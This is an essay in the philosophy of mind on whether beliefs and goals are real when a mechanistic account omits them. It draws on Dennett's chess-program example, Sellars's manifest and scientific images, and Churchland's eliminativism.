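# Are beliefs and goals real properties of a system if a mechanistic account of it never mentions them?

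## What intentional and mechanistic descriptions say, and what is in dispute

People explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Biologists and engineers also explain people, animals and machines by their parts and what those parts do, and such a mechanistic explanation may never use the word "belief". Philosophers of mind disagree about what follows. Some conclude that beliefs and goals are only a useful way of talking. Others hold that they are real features of the system that mechanistic explanations lack words for.

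The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives an example in a review of *The Language of Thought* by Jerry Fodor, who held that to believe something is to have a sentence of an inner code in one's head. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, recalls a chess program's designer complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many levels of explicit representation contained anything that meant "I should get my queen out early".

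### The chess program described twice

Dennett gives no details of the code, but the philosopher Robert Cummins worked out several ways a program could come to play like this. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) gives little importance to the mere absence of a line of code about early queen moves, because a program might have a general rule for setting itself the goal of moving its highest-rated piece. Running that rule in the opening could write "deploy the queen" into the machine's memory. The running system would then contain the goal, but someone who had read only the code would miss it. The puzzling case is one in which no such goal appears even while the program runs.

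In one of his versions, the program checks its pieces in order of value, starting with the least valuable, and turns to a more valuable piece only if no less valuable one has an acceptable move. The programmer wrote the scoring routine with the middle and end of the game in mind, and it gives high scores to aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so none of the less valuable pieces has a move that scores high enough, and the program moves its queen much too early, even though the ordering looks like a safeguard against this.

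That describes the program by its parts: an ordering, a scoring routine, a standard for acceptable moves, and the sequence in which they run. The designer's remark describes the same program as having a goal, winning, and a poor opinion about how to achieve it. An opponent who has never seen the code can use this second description, and may have no other. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) says that one could predict the best chess computers of the time from their goals and information when no other kind of prediction was manageable. He adds that tracing the electricity through the machine until it printed a move would also work in principle, but would take enormous and pointless labour.

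An intentional description describes a system in terms of states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and it has no special link with doing things on purpose. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a search for unicorns, even though unicorns do not exist. Many intentional states are propositional attitudes, which we report with a "that" clause or its equivalent, as when one person believes that it is raining and another hopes that it is. The belief and the hope have the same content, which is what a state is about, or the condition under which it is true or satisfied. Here, the belief is true and the hope is satisfied if it is raining. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of predicting and explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. A mechanistic description, by contrast, gives the parts of a system,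 what each part does, and how the whole is organised.

### The argument from omission

Anyone who sets the two descriptions of the program side by side may feel that one of them is now redundant. Call the reasoning behind that feeling the argument from omission:

1. A complete mechanistic account of a system mentions only parts, activities and organisation.
2. That account explains everything the system does.
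3. What a complete explanatory account does not mention is not a real property of the system.

So intentional properties, such as believing that the queen should come out early, are not real.

The chess program raises a problem for premise 1, even though the premise looks like a matter of definition. To score moves, the scoring routine needs some record of where the pieces stand. Cummins counts that record as a representation of the board, which gives it content. Dennett similarly says that in psychology, beliefs and desires "disappear" at the level of inner processes, and representations "of other sorts on other topics" replace them. An account can therefore leave out beliefs and still include many states that are about things. Whether the sciences of mechanism could do without content altogether is a separate and harder question.

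Premise 2 draws support from the thought that someone with unlimited patience could derive each move from the circuitry. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett 1992) illustrates what such a person might still lack. In this fable, investigators study strings of symbols that one box sends to another. Each string has one of three effects, which they call red, green and amber. They can work through the second box's program by hand for any string. They know that a string picked at random almost always comes out amber, and that the odds are better than a billion to one that a string from the first box comes out red or green. But they cannot tell which of the two it will be without running the program. They do not realise that the strings make statements, and that red and green separate the true ones from the false. They have explained every individual effect, but they cannot explain a regularity across those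 effects. A defender of premise 2 can reply that the regularity follows from the workings of the boxes, whether or not anyone notices it. That seems right, but it makes "explains" mean something like "entails", and most people want considerably more than that from an explanation.

The argument leans hardest on premise 3, and there is a well-known sort of case in which premise 3 fails.

### Temperature, phlogiston and clocks

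Take a sealed flask of helium, at rest and in equilibrium, and suppose that someone has listed the position and velocity of every atom in it. The word "temperature" is nowhere in the list. But with the mass of a helium atom to hand, anyone can calculate the temperature from the list:

T = m(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²) / 3Nk

Here m is the mass of one atom, N is the number of atoms, the v's are their speeds, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the root-mean-square speed is about 1,370 metres per second, the flask is at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm day. The calculated quantity does what temperature does, because it determines which way heat will flow when the flask touches another body and, with the density, how hard the gas presses on the glass. The list therefore left out no fact by omitting the word "temperature".

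This shows that "mention" has two readings. If premise 3 is about words, it is false, because it would imply that temperature isn't real. If it is about facts, it is hard to dispute, but then premise 1 needs an argument, because a mechanistic account may include the belief without having a word for it. Someone would have to show that no arrangement of the parts, under any name, is the belief. The argument from omission gets much of its appeal from switching between the two readings.

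Philosophers say that temperature supervenes on the motions of the atoms, meaning that no two systems can differ in the higher-level property without differing in the lower-level ones. Two flasks whose atoms have the same motions must have the same temperature, though many different combinations of motions give 300 kelvin. Fodor accepted the same principle for minds. Dennett (1988) writes in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* that the brains of organisms differ whenever their minds differ.

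How much of the world belongs in the lower-level description is open to argument, though. In another of Cummins's versions the program has a set of weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Two copies of that program could be identical in every bit, and the one that met strong players would bring its queen out early while the other did not. A list of parts that stops at the edge of the machine would then miss what the designer noticed. (Cummins thinks the designer's remark is misleading in this version. The goal of drawing the queen out is the opponent's.)

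Supervenience is also too easily satisfied to settle whether a property is real. A property that nothing has supervenes on everything, since no two things ever differ in it. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. There is no such substance, so the property of containing it supervenes on everything. Lavoisier's account of burning, which replaced theirs, doesn't mention phlogiston, just as the list of atoms doesn't mention temperature. But phlogiston, unlike temperature, can't be calculated from the account that omits it. Burning bodies take up oxygen, metals get heavier when they burn, and nothing in the process does what the older chemists thought phlogiston did.

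The useful question about belief is whether anything in the system, or in the system and its surroundings, does enough of what beliefs are meant to do. Because "enough" is vague, the answer may be neither a clear yes nor a clear no. Dennett offers the gene as an example. Geneticists learned a great deal by treating Mendel's genes as simple stretches of DNA, but the mismatches they found between the two may be serious enough to suggest that there are no genes as the classical theory understood them. Similarly, something real could underlie what we call belief without fitting the word well.

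The comparison with phlogiston also assumes that belief is something a theory posits. Folk psychology is usually understood this way, but Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, argues against the central version of this view, which treats propositional attitudes as mental states that cause people's actions. If she is right, people who talk about beliefs in everyday life are not making claims about inner causes, so a failure to find such causes would not prove them wrong.

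Nobody has a formula for belief, as they do for temperature. The example of clocks suggests that this may matter less than it seems. Dennett asks what physical feature a grandfather clock, a digital wristwatch and a sundial share when they all show ten in the morning. He doubts that the language of physics and chemistry could supply a predicate that picks out all and only clocks, yet every clock is a physical thing, and nobody concludes that clocks don't exist. A sceptic about belief can answer that clocks are clocks only because people use them to tell the time, so they are a poor model for something that is supposed to belong to the system itself.

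### Four things "real" can mean

The sceptic takes "real" to mean independent of any observer. Beliefs appear to fail this test on Dennett's account, because he says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He considers it misplaced to doubt that the chess computer "really" has beliefs, since his definition requires only that ascribing them should explain and predict its behaviour. But the person making the predictions does not determine whether they come true. The program loses time with its queen even against opponents who have no theory about it. Something about the program is therefore independent of observers, and the disagreement is over whether to call it belief.

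"Real" can also mean causally effective. Fodor thought beliefs were real in this sense. Dennett summarizes Fodor's Intentional Realism as the view that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". The worry about the chess program is that its scoring routine seems to move the queen without any belief about queens helping to cause the move.

A property may count as real because explanations can't do without it, but then it matters who is explaining, and for what purpose. The American philosopher W. V. Quine granted that people cannot manage daily life without the language of belief and desire. He still called it an "essentially dramatic idiom" and doubted that anyone could make real science from it in a straightforward way. The program's human opponents need to mention its goals, although a being that could follow every electron might not.

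Last, "real" may mean present as a distinct part. The opinion about the queen is not real in this sense, since no part carries it in the interesting versions of the story. Temperature isn't either, since no atom or corner of the flask is the temperature, and that is a good reason not to read premise 3 this way. The demand for a distinct part is more plausible for belief in particular, and Cummins makes a version of it. He holds that a system believes something only if it has a representation with that content, can use it as a premise in reasoning, and can assess it against evidence. By this standard, even a program containing the instruction to deploy the queen early would not believe that it should. It would carry out the instruction much as a rubber band carries out the rule "if pulled, stretch". Cummins still thinks the designer was talking about something, because the system contains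 the information without any symbol for it, and that information helps to explain the play. So someone can deny that the program has a belief and still hold that an intentional description of it is true.

The main positions part company at different points in the argument:

- Eliminativists accept the conclusion, and expect a better theory to replace talk of beliefs and desires.
- Fictionalists agree that such talk is not literally true, but would keep it, as people keep a useful fiction or metaphor.
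- Inner-state realists such as Fodor deny premise 1, because they expect a complete account of the mechanism to include distinct internal states that carry the contents of beliefs and cause behaviour.
- Philosophers who think that cognitive science already explains by content deny premise 1 as well, without asking for a separate state for each belief.
- Reductionists deny premise 3 if it concerns words, and hold that the mechanism fixes the facts about belief as the atoms fix the temperature.
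- Interpretationists deny premise 3 on the ground that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best rational sense of its behaviour, even if no part corresponds to them.
- Dennett's later defence of beliefs as real patterns also puts pressure on premise 2, since an account that follows every part can miss a regularity in what the whole does.
- Those who think that beliefs cause things which their parts do not cause reject premise 2 outright.

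## The manifest image and the scientific image

The dispute over the chess program is part of a larger conflict between how people grow up seeing themselves and how the sciences are coming to describe them. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) thought this was the main problem facing philosophers of his time. His 1960 lectures on it, published as *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), describe two ways of seeing human beings. In the manifest image, they are persons who think, decide and act for reasons. In the scientific image, they are very complicated physical systems. Each image could be taken for a complete account, and Sellars wanted to keep both in view at once, as a stereoscope lets someone see two flat pictures as a single scene with depth.

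Sellars describes the manifest and scientific images as idealisations, like a frictionless body in mechanics, and uses them to make sense of how philosophical ideas have developed. He doesn't mean that either conception is an illusion when he calls it an image.

### Correlation and postulation

The manifest image is a refined version of the framework in which people first became aware of themselves as people in the world. Its basic objects include persons, animals, lower forms of life, and "merely material" things such as rivers and stones. Sellars thinks persons are primary among these because of how the framework developed. He imagines an "original" image in which everything was a person. If the wind blew down a house, it had either decided to, and might have been persuaded not to, or acted thoughtlessly. Later, people stopped believing that the wind had plans and attributed only habits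 and impulses to it. Eventually they stopped implying even that it knew what it was doing.

Sellars says that being a tree was once a way of being a person, as being a triangle is a way of being a plane figure. When people stopped seeing trees as persons, they therefore changed their concept of a tree as well as their beliefs about trees, which he says is unlike giving up a superstition. On this account, the manifest image starts with intentional description, and people come to talk of mere things by stripping away parts of that description.

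Sellars's manifest image includes some scientific methods and is not just what people believed before they knew better. People who stay within it can gather statistics, test generalisations and discard the ones that fail. They can find out, for example, that litmus paper turns red in acid. By his stipulation, they can't explain such a correlation by postulating things that nobody can perceive. A chemist who explains the red litmus by its chemical composition, and by how substances of that composition absorb and emit light, has moved into the scientific image. Sellars admits that scientists have always used correlation and postulation together, and that a purely correlational science is a fiction, though a useful one. He also says that "postulational" or "theoretical" would have been a better name than "scientific".

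This puts much of psychology on the manifest side. A psychologist who uses the everyday vocabulary of thoughts and feelings, and insists on behavioural evidence for every claim about them, is still working within the manifest image. Sellars calls behaviourism of this kind "simply good sense". Similarly, an opponent who has played the chess program a hundred times and counted how often it brings its queen out early has sound evidence about the program but no theory of its parts.

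The scientific image combines many images, since the physicist, the biochemist and the physiologist each have one. Sellars thinks they can be combined because a biochemical compound can be identical with a pattern of particles, even though biochemists and physicists use different instruments and procedures. This means that biochemists need no variables beyond those definable in terms of atomic physics, though a physicist who knew how simple patterns of particles behave might not easily work out how very complex ones do. Perhaps only biochemists, using their own methods, could ever discover the laws of biochemical compounds. If the same holds at every level up through the nervous system, as Sellars provisionally assumes, a human being is a complex physical system, and mechanistic descriptions belong to the scientific image.

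The argument that the scientific image is complete starts from the limits of correlation. A zoologist can relate what an earthworm does to its surroundings without knowing any physiology, but the relations hold only in standard conditions. Explaining why they hold there and break down elsewhere takes chemistry, parasitology, neurophysiology and so on. A framework that explains both seems able to explain everything. The manifest image then seems to be an inadequate likeness of reality that people keep because it is useful. Philosophers who endorse the manifest image reply that scientists base all their theories on observations of perceptible things, so they can't discard the manifest image without discarding the basis of those theories. Sellars accepts that scientists' methods depend on the manifest image, but he denies that this makes it the true account of what exists.

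### The ladder and the pink ice cube

How, then, does an ordinary object relate to the particles that physicists find where it is? Sellars considers three answers:

- The object is identical with a system of imperceptible particles, as a forest is identical with a number of trees.
- Only the manifest object really exists, and talk of particles is an abstract or symbolic way of representing it.
- The manifest object is an appearance, to human minds, of a reality that consists of systems of particles.

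Sellars tests the identity claim with the principle that every property of a system consists of properties of its parts and relations between them.

A ladder conforms to this. None of its pieces is a ladder, but being a ladder consists only in having pieces of certain shapes and sizes that fit together in a certain way. Temperature also conforms, as the formula for the flask of helium shows.

A pink ice cube seems different. It looks pink through and through, and every region of it, however small, is pink. Sellars calls this "ultimate homogeneity". Being pink doesn't appear to consist of colourless particles having certain properties and relations, in the way that being a ladder consists of facts about rungs and rails. So if the ice cube is strictly a system of such particles, the system isn't pink in the sense in which the manifest cube is. The principle therefore rules out the view that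 the manifest cube is identical with the system of particles. Sellars also rejects the view that particles are only a device for representing manifest objects. According to *Wilfrid Sellars*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by his former student Willem deVries, his reason is that anyone with good reason to accept a theory has good reason to believe in the entities it postulates. Sellars adopts the remaining view, that the pink cube is an appearance.

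An obvious objection, inspired by the British philosopher G. E. Moore, is that people know perfectly well that chairs and ice cubes exist and have colours. Sellars answers that this knowledge belongs to the framework under challenge and so can't be used to defend it. He takes more seriously the argument that the framework must be accurate because people get around in the world so well by using it. But if manifest objects are similar enough in structure to their scientific counterparts, he says, that similarity explains the success. The same reply can be made about belief. The opponent who chases the chess program's queen repeatedly predicts its moves correctly, and someone who has read the code can explain why by pointing to the scoring routine. Successful prediction alone therefore doesn't refute the argument from omission. But if the program's structure matches the opponent's description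 closely enough to explain that success, one can fairly ask why that structure shouldn't count as what the opponent was describing.

Sellars's principle also strengthens premise 3 of that argument, the step from omission to unreality, by adding a test for whether an account of the parts has omitted a fact or only a word. If the property consists of properties and relations of the parts, as temperature does, the system can have it even though the account never mentions it; otherwise, the system doesn't have it.

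But Sellars doesn't defend the principle in the essay, and he says there that it needs a defence. Anyone who thinks that wholes can have new properties, over and above anything in their parts, will reject it. It is also too strong as it stands. A coin is legal tender, but its being legal tender doesn't consist of relations among the bits of metal in it. Cummins's two identical copies of the chess program raise the same problem. To be plausible, the principle would have to allow relations to things outside the system, and it would then support premise 3 much less.

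### From colour to sensation

If the pink cube is an appearance, the pink has to be located somewhere other than the cube. Descartes and other interpreters of the new physics located it in the perceiver's mind, as a quality of sensation. They could comfortably do so while they thought of the mind as something other than a system of particles. But once physiologists describe the perceiver as a system of particles too, the pink again has no obvious place.

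Sellars argues that a sensation of pink can't be identical with any neural state that the science of his day could define. An expanse of colour divides endlessly into smaller expanses of colour, whereas the state of a group of neurons eventually divides into states of single neurons, which aren't states of groups. Going down to biochemistry only produces smaller grains. Philosophers call this the grain argument. "Grain" here refers to the graininess of matter, not to how finely a description distinguishes the states of a system.

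Sellars must then accept either that neurophysiology is incomplete and must add new objects that really are homogeneous, or that it is complete and pink exists nowhere in space and time, not even in experience. If pink exists nowhere, it is hard to see how anything could even seem pink. He therefore suspected that physics would have to change. Particles might be a convenient way of dividing up a continuous process, and sensory qualities might belong to that process, but only where it takes a form as complex as a nervous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that he would still have called such qualities physical, in the sense that they have a place in space and time. They would not be definable in the terms that suffice to describe the universe before life began.

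Landy (2019), in *Sellars's Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes*, answers critics who don't think the argument gets this far:

- C. A. Hooker points out that people may fail to experience colours as complex without experiencing them as simple. He also asks why a later, better concept of colour should have to keep the homogeneity of the old one.
- James McGilvray suggests that "homogeneous" may work like an adverb. A freshly painted bench needn't be fresh, and something homogeneously red needn't be a homogeneous thing.
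- Dennett finds it far from obvious that any "volumes of pink" exist in the sense that Sellars requires. He thinks that what distinguishes seeing something as pink from merely believing it to be pink is how the state came about.

Landy replies that Sellars needs colour to be somehow present in experience to explain that difference. He concedes that the difference isn't enough by itself, since it could be explained in other ways, and he adds a Kantian argument that no one could experience objects without representing them as homogeneous. This is a strong claim. Hooker's first objection seems right about what anyone can learn by looking at an ice cube, and the argument depends on homogeneity.

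Though doubtful, this argument shows how premise 3 works. Sellars notes that neurophysiologists leave out homogeneous pink and infers that neurophysiology is incomplete. Premise 3 allows this inference because it applies only to complete accounts. Two people can therefore accept the premise and still disagree about an account that omits some property, one concluding that the property is unreal and the other that the account is unfinished. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to show independently that the account is complete, as premise 2 of the argument from omission claims.

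### Thoughts and chess by telegraph

Sellars thinks that the problem with sensations doesn't arise for thoughts, because people conceive of thoughts differently.

Novelists often show what a character is thinking by quoting the thoughts as if they were speech. Sellars takes this as a clue that people conceive of thoughts as inner events that resemble speech and that speech naturally expresses. Someone who is aware of thinking that it is cold outside knows that an event is occurring that the sentence "It is cold outside" would express, but this awareness doesn't reveal what the event consists of. Sellars compares this conception of thoughts to the idea of germs before anyone had seen one. A physician might have modelled germs on a colony of rabbits, since they multiply and spread, while supposing them too small to see and able to cause disease. That conception would still have allowed the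 discovery that germs are bacilli.

Chess offers a closer comparison. People following a foreign game by telegraph might read that White has played P-K3 and Black P-QB3, which in the notation of the time means that each player has advanced a pawn one square. The readers don't know what shape the pieces are, or whether the board lies flat or hangs on a wall. They still know that pawns have moved, because a pawn is whatever plays the part of a pawn. A list of the motions of every atom in the room where the game is played would not contain the word "castling", even if the players had castled.

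If thoughts are likewise whatever plays a certain role, Sellars sees no barrier in principle to identifying them with neural processes. He considers this more straightforward than identifying a table with its particles, because it leaves no quality unexplained. However, people conceive of a sensation of a blue triangle by analogy with a blue, triangular surface. This analogy concerns the blue itself rather than a role, so whatever the sensation turns out to be must have a quality sufficiently like that blue.

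Sellars models thoughts on language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes three sorts of connection that, for him, fix what a piece of language means. Applied to thoughts, these connections make up the part a thought plays. The thought that it is raining typically arises when someone sees or hears rain. It leads by inference to other thoughts, such as that the street will be wet. In someone who wants to stay dry, it leads to action, as when the woman takes her umbrella. To ascribe the thought to her is to say that something with these connections is active in whatever controls her behaviour.

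In a 1956 paper, Sellars had already told a story about how people could have acquired such a concept. He imagined ancestors who could describe the world and discuss what words mean but had no notion of inner states. To explain why people still act sensibly when they are silent, these ancestors postulate inner episodes modeled on speech. If talk of thoughts began as something like a theory, a better theory might in principle replace it, as his student Paul Churchland concluded.

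Premise 3 therefore has the same problem with thoughts as it had with temperature. A neuroscientist's account could omit the words "she thinks that it is raining" and still include the thought, if it includes a process that plays the thought's role. But Sellars shows only that the concept of a thought allows this. Whether brains contain such processes is an empirical question, and he called the comparison between speech, computer circuits and neural organisation "more or less speculative". The thoughts he discusses are also events, and it isn't clear that a standing opinion, such as the chess program's opinion about its queen, corresponds to any event or item.

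### What it adds to call someone a person

Thinking is also like chess in having standards. A player who moves a pawn backwards has done something wrong, not just unusual, because the rules define what a pawn may do. According to Sellars, nobody can think without being able to measure their thoughts by what is correct, relevant or supported by evidence, and these standards apply to everyone, regardless of how any particular person thinks.

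At the end of the essay, Sellars applies this to persons. Suppose someone says that a man wanted to do one thing, thought it his duty to do another, and was forced to do a third. Sellars says the speaker is describing the man but also doing "something more". To think of a creature as a person is to see oneself and it as members of a community, with rights and duties towards each other. A community's principles are intentions its members share, of the form "We shall do this in such circumstances". Someone who thinks such a thought is rehearsing an intention, not classifying or explaining anything.

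Sellars holds that no one could reconstruct the framework of persons from scientific concepts, for the strictly logical reason that statements about what is the case don't imply what anyone ought to do. He doesn't argue for this claim explicitly in the essay, so it has much the same standing there as his principle about wholes and parts. He proposes that the framework should be "joined" to the scientific image. A doctor could describe a patient, a drug and its effects entirely in scientific terms, but to treat anyone the doctor would also need the thought "I shall give it now", which more descriptions wouldn't supply.

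This explains why the eliminativism of some of his students never tempted him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites his slogan that "science is the measure of all things", which sounds like a more sweeping version of premise 3, but he applied it only to describing and explaining the world. In his view, people also use the language of beliefs and intentions for other purposes. A complete description of the world doesn't count against those uses, just as a complete description of a kitchen doesn't count against the instruction to wash one's hands.

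This supports the view that beliefs are real properties less than its defenders might hope. If ascribing an intention partly involves applying a standard, an explanatory account that omits this part gives no evidence against it, but the standard isn't a property of the system either. Whatever the speaker describes about the man might be a property, but that again depends on whether something in him plays the right role.

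The restriction to persons would also make the designer's remark about the chess program's queen a metaphor. Sellars says that only a being that can deliberate can properly be said to act, even from habit, and he considers it a metaphor to say that an earthworm in a maze has acquired the habit of turning right. In a 1981 paper, however, he allowed that animals represent things as having certain features and can pass from "smoke here" to "fire nearby", although they have no symbols for "if" or "all". On his later view, then, something can have states with content without belonging to any community of persons.

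### Completeness without persons

deVries (2012), in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, finds a puzzle in all this. Sellars presents the scientific image as complete, and then says that people must enrich it with the language of intentions. A complete framework, as deVries understands it, has every basic kind of object that anyone needs in order to describe and explain the world, and every predicate as well. The language of intentions seems to add to both.

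Joining the language of intentions to the scientific image adds predicates, because no one can define "intends" in the vocabulary of the natural sciences. It apparently also adds objects, by bringing in persons as new basic individuals. Anyone can report that Anna intends to put things right, but only Anna can express the intention, by saying "I will make it right". Full command of the language requires being able to express intentions, and the word "I" in such expressions refers to a person. In the manifest image, a person is a basic individual and not a system of parts.

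Sellars holds that statements about what people ought to do can be true, just as "Diamonds are the hardest substance known" is. As deVries points out, Sellars therefore can't defend an account that omits such truths by denying that they exist. Sellars also explains truth itself by a standard, which is what speakers may correctly assert under the rules of their language.

The better reply, which deVries finds in Sellars's own work and traces to Kant, is that "person" is a functional concept. Persons may really be systems of many parts, although the concept of a person isn't the concept of such a system. A scientist could then describe them completely by mentioning the framework of persons without using it, much as a historian can report that a court found a man guilty without finding him guilty herself. The description would cover physical systems whose states other systems of the same kind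 can interpret as perceptions, thoughts and actions. Persons would exist because some systems use the framework, and we wouldn't need to add any new basic objects.

deVries isn't satisfied. Describing is something that people do, and they do it well or badly by standards of evidence and inference. He distinguishes the theories that scientists produce, most of which contain no mention of persons or norms, from the activity of producing them, which involves both at every step. Scientists design experiments properly or improperly, and give one another credit and blame. If they gave up the framework of persons altogether, they would lose the notion of a valid argument along with it. This is also why he distrusts the line that Sellars draws between what scientists depend on for their methods and what really exists. He concludes that the objects people are committed to when they deliberate and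 act have as good a claim to be real as those they are committed to when they describe.

That last step is open to doubt. A map requires a surveyor, but it can be accurate and complete without showing the surveyor. deVries's conclusion also depends on the claim that describing can't be separated from practical commitments and given priority over them. He presents this claim more as the direction of his thinking than as something he has proved.

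If he is right, premise 3 faces a dilemma when applied to an account of everything. Either the account includes persons and their standards, and so doesn't omit intentional description, or it leaves them out and is incomplete. But the argument from omission concerns one system at a time. deVries agrees that a scientist could describe any particular person without referring to persons, and denies only that anyone could do this for everybody at once. Someone who describes the workings of a chess program, or of another person's brain, isn't part of what she is describing, so her own reliance on reasons and standards doesn't show that the system believes anything.

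## Denying that beliefs exist: eliminativism and fictionalism

Sellars's student Paul Churchland thinks beliefs could turn out not to exist, as phlogiston did. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he expects a completed neuroscience to replace folk psychology rather than explain what beliefs and desires really are.

He doesn't rely on the argument from omission. It would matter little to him that neuroscientists never used the word "belief" if something in the brain did the work of beliefs. He thinks that probably nothing does, because folk psychology is a bad theory of what goes on in there:

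1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" and "desire" are among its theoretical terms.
2. It leaves most of mental life unexplained.
3. It has hardly improved in twenty-five centuries.
4. Its categories don't fit those of the sciences that are coming to explain human behaviour.
5. A theory with this record is a serious candidate for elimination, along with the things it postulates.

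### The case against folk psychology

Churchland's evidence for premise 1 is that people explain and predict behaviour by rough laws, even if they seldom state them. For example, if someone believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, they believe that q. He compares this with the gas law, by which a gas with pressure P, volume V and quantity μ has a temperature of PV/μR, barring very high pressure or density. Putting a number in place of n turns "has a temperature of n kelvin" into a definite predicate, just as putting a proposition in place of p does for "believes that p". Physicists use arithmetical relations between numbers to state their laws, while ordinary people use logical relations between propositions. Churchland therefore treats the aboutness of beliefs as a structural feature of a theory, with a close counterpart in physics, although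 many philosophers had thought it set beliefs apart from anything physical.

If he is right, introspection cannot settle the question. Someone who feels certain that she notices a belief in herself is applying the theory to her own case, and she may be as mistaken as the people who thought they saw the sphere of the heavens turn every day.

Under premise 2, Churchland lists mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the function of sleep, visual illusions, catching a ball on the run, and the speed with which people remember something relevant. Learning is the worst case. On the folk account, to learn is to acquire and store propositional attitudes. But forming and storing such attitudes is a skill that infants have to learn, so the account can't explain how they learn it. (Fodor's answer was that infants think in an inner code from birth.)

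As for premise 3, Churchland, like Sellars, thinks that people once explained even the wind in this way. Over the last two or three thousand years, they have come to apply such explanations literally only to the higher animals, and he says that even there we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. He thinks folk psychology does worst on premise 4. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into a single account of human beings, and nobody has found a place in it for beliefs, just as alchemy must have seemed out of place when chemists were working out the elements.

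Churchland claims only that folk psychology is a "serious candidate" for elimination, and he says he is exploring a possibility. He imagines neuroscientists who describe brain states as solid figures in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the figures move and change. Any sentence a person would confidently assert is a one-dimensional projection of such a figure, like a shadow on a wall. Sentences would then carry enough information for people to communicate and get by with folk psychology, even though no brain state obeyed its laws. In a more speculative scenario, people link their brains directly, much as about 200 million fibres link the two halves of each brain. At one bit per second each, those fibres carry 200 million bits per second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. People linked this way might give up speech and therefore stop talking about beliefs.

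### How well the premises hold up

Philosophers agree less about premise 1 than they used to. Several contributors dispute something close to it in *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue of Studia Semiotyczne on a book by Krzysztof Poslajko. Joanna Komorowska-Mach distinguishes between people's skill at understanding each other, the way they talk about minds, and the theory that philosophers reconstruct from that talk. She thinks the skill is holistic and need not pick out separate beliefs and desires. In her view, people divide their understanding into separate beliefs when they put it into words, because language makes them use nouns and clauses. Kalis, in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, doubts that someone who says "Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her health" is making any claim about inner causes. The word "because" doesn't show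 that the speaker is making one, since a glass can also break because it was fragile, as Eric Schwitzgebel points out in the same issue.

If these critics are right, Churchland's target is a theory that some philosophers hold but most people don't. Poslajko replies that people do at least think of beliefs as stored in the mind and activated in the right circumstances. He admits that neither side has a quick argument about what "because" means here.

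Others deny premise 1 because they think folk psychology describes how a rational creature ought to think, and an ideal isn't false just because people fall short of it. Churchland answers that a law can use logical relations without being an ideal, just as the gas law uses arithmetic without being one. He thinks people simply happen to value most of the patterns folk psychology describes, but not all of them. For example, someone who wants a thing with all her heart and learns that she can't have it will usually be shattered, and nobody treats that as a standard to live up to. This reply works against anyone who derives the standards from logic alone, but less well against Sellars, who thought that nobody can think at all without measuring their thoughts by standards.

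Premise 2 supports less than it seems to. A theory isn't false because it fails to explain things outside its subject, and probably no one ever relied on beliefs to explain sleep. Churchland grants that these failures don't yet make folk psychology false, only superficial. The point about learning is more damaging, but it mainly suggests that brains do a great deal without beliefs, which is compatible with their using beliefs for some things. The history behind premise 3 is ambiguous too, because people who stopped ascribing anger to the wind were correcting a mistake in how they applied the theory. Churchland's better point is that people haven't improved the theory where they still use it.

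The obvious evidence for folk psychology is that it works. Churchland himself calls ordinary people's success at predicting behaviour remarkable, though he suspects that they apply the theory selectively and force their interpretations to fit. But a theory can work even if the things it postulates don't exist. The American philosopher Stephen Stich (1992), in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, mentions research on "folk physics", the information people use to find their way around the physical world. Many people's judgements fit medieval physics better than Newton's. On the medieval theory, a thrown stone carries an impetus that gradually runs out. There is no such impetus, but people who think this way can still throw and catch, because friction and air resistance slow everyday objects much as a dwindling impetus would. An eliminativist needs a comparable explanation of why talk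 of beliefs works. Churchland's solids and shadows would be one, but he made them up to show what an explanation might look like.

Amir Horowitz, another contributor to the special issue, argues that a theory's predictive success supports only the parts its predictions depend on. He thinks predictions based on belief depend only on inner states that have logical structure but aren't about anything. On his view, someone who predicts what the woman with the umbrella will do is tracking something real in her head, and is wrong only in supposing that it is about rain.

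Premise 4 concerns functionalists, who say that beliefs fail to reduce to neuroscience for a harmless reason. They define a belief by its causes and effects, so systems made of quite different materials can have beliefs. Churchland replies with a parody. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits in the matter, one of which they called mercury. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, a disposition to shine, melt when heated, and so on. The alchemist could then have argued that because many materials can be in this state, chemists can't reduce it and needn't try. Churchland thinks the same trick could save phlogiston.

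The parody shows that functional definitions are easy to write. It doesn't show that things which fail to reduce don't exist, since clocks exist and fail to reduce too. The alchemist's shiny things that melt also exist, but his classification cuts across the chemists' and lets him predict almost nothing that he hadn't already put into the definition. Belief would have the same problem if those who believe a given thing had nothing in common beyond what it takes to count as believing it.

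### From "no role in science" to "no such thing"

Stich separates two claims that eliminativists might make if neuroscientists finish their theory and it never mentions beliefs. The weaker claim is that beliefs and desires play no role in a mature theory of the causes of human behaviour. The stronger is that beliefs and desires don't exist, just as witches don't. Some philosophers argue for the weaker claim by comparing the structure that folk psychology gives the mind with the structure of a promising scientific model, as William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon did with neural networks. Others are suspicious of the idea that mental states have content, because they can't see how one physical thing could be about another. Eliminativists usually offer the weaker claim in support of the stronger, although Stich finds it "far from clear how the argument is supposed to run".

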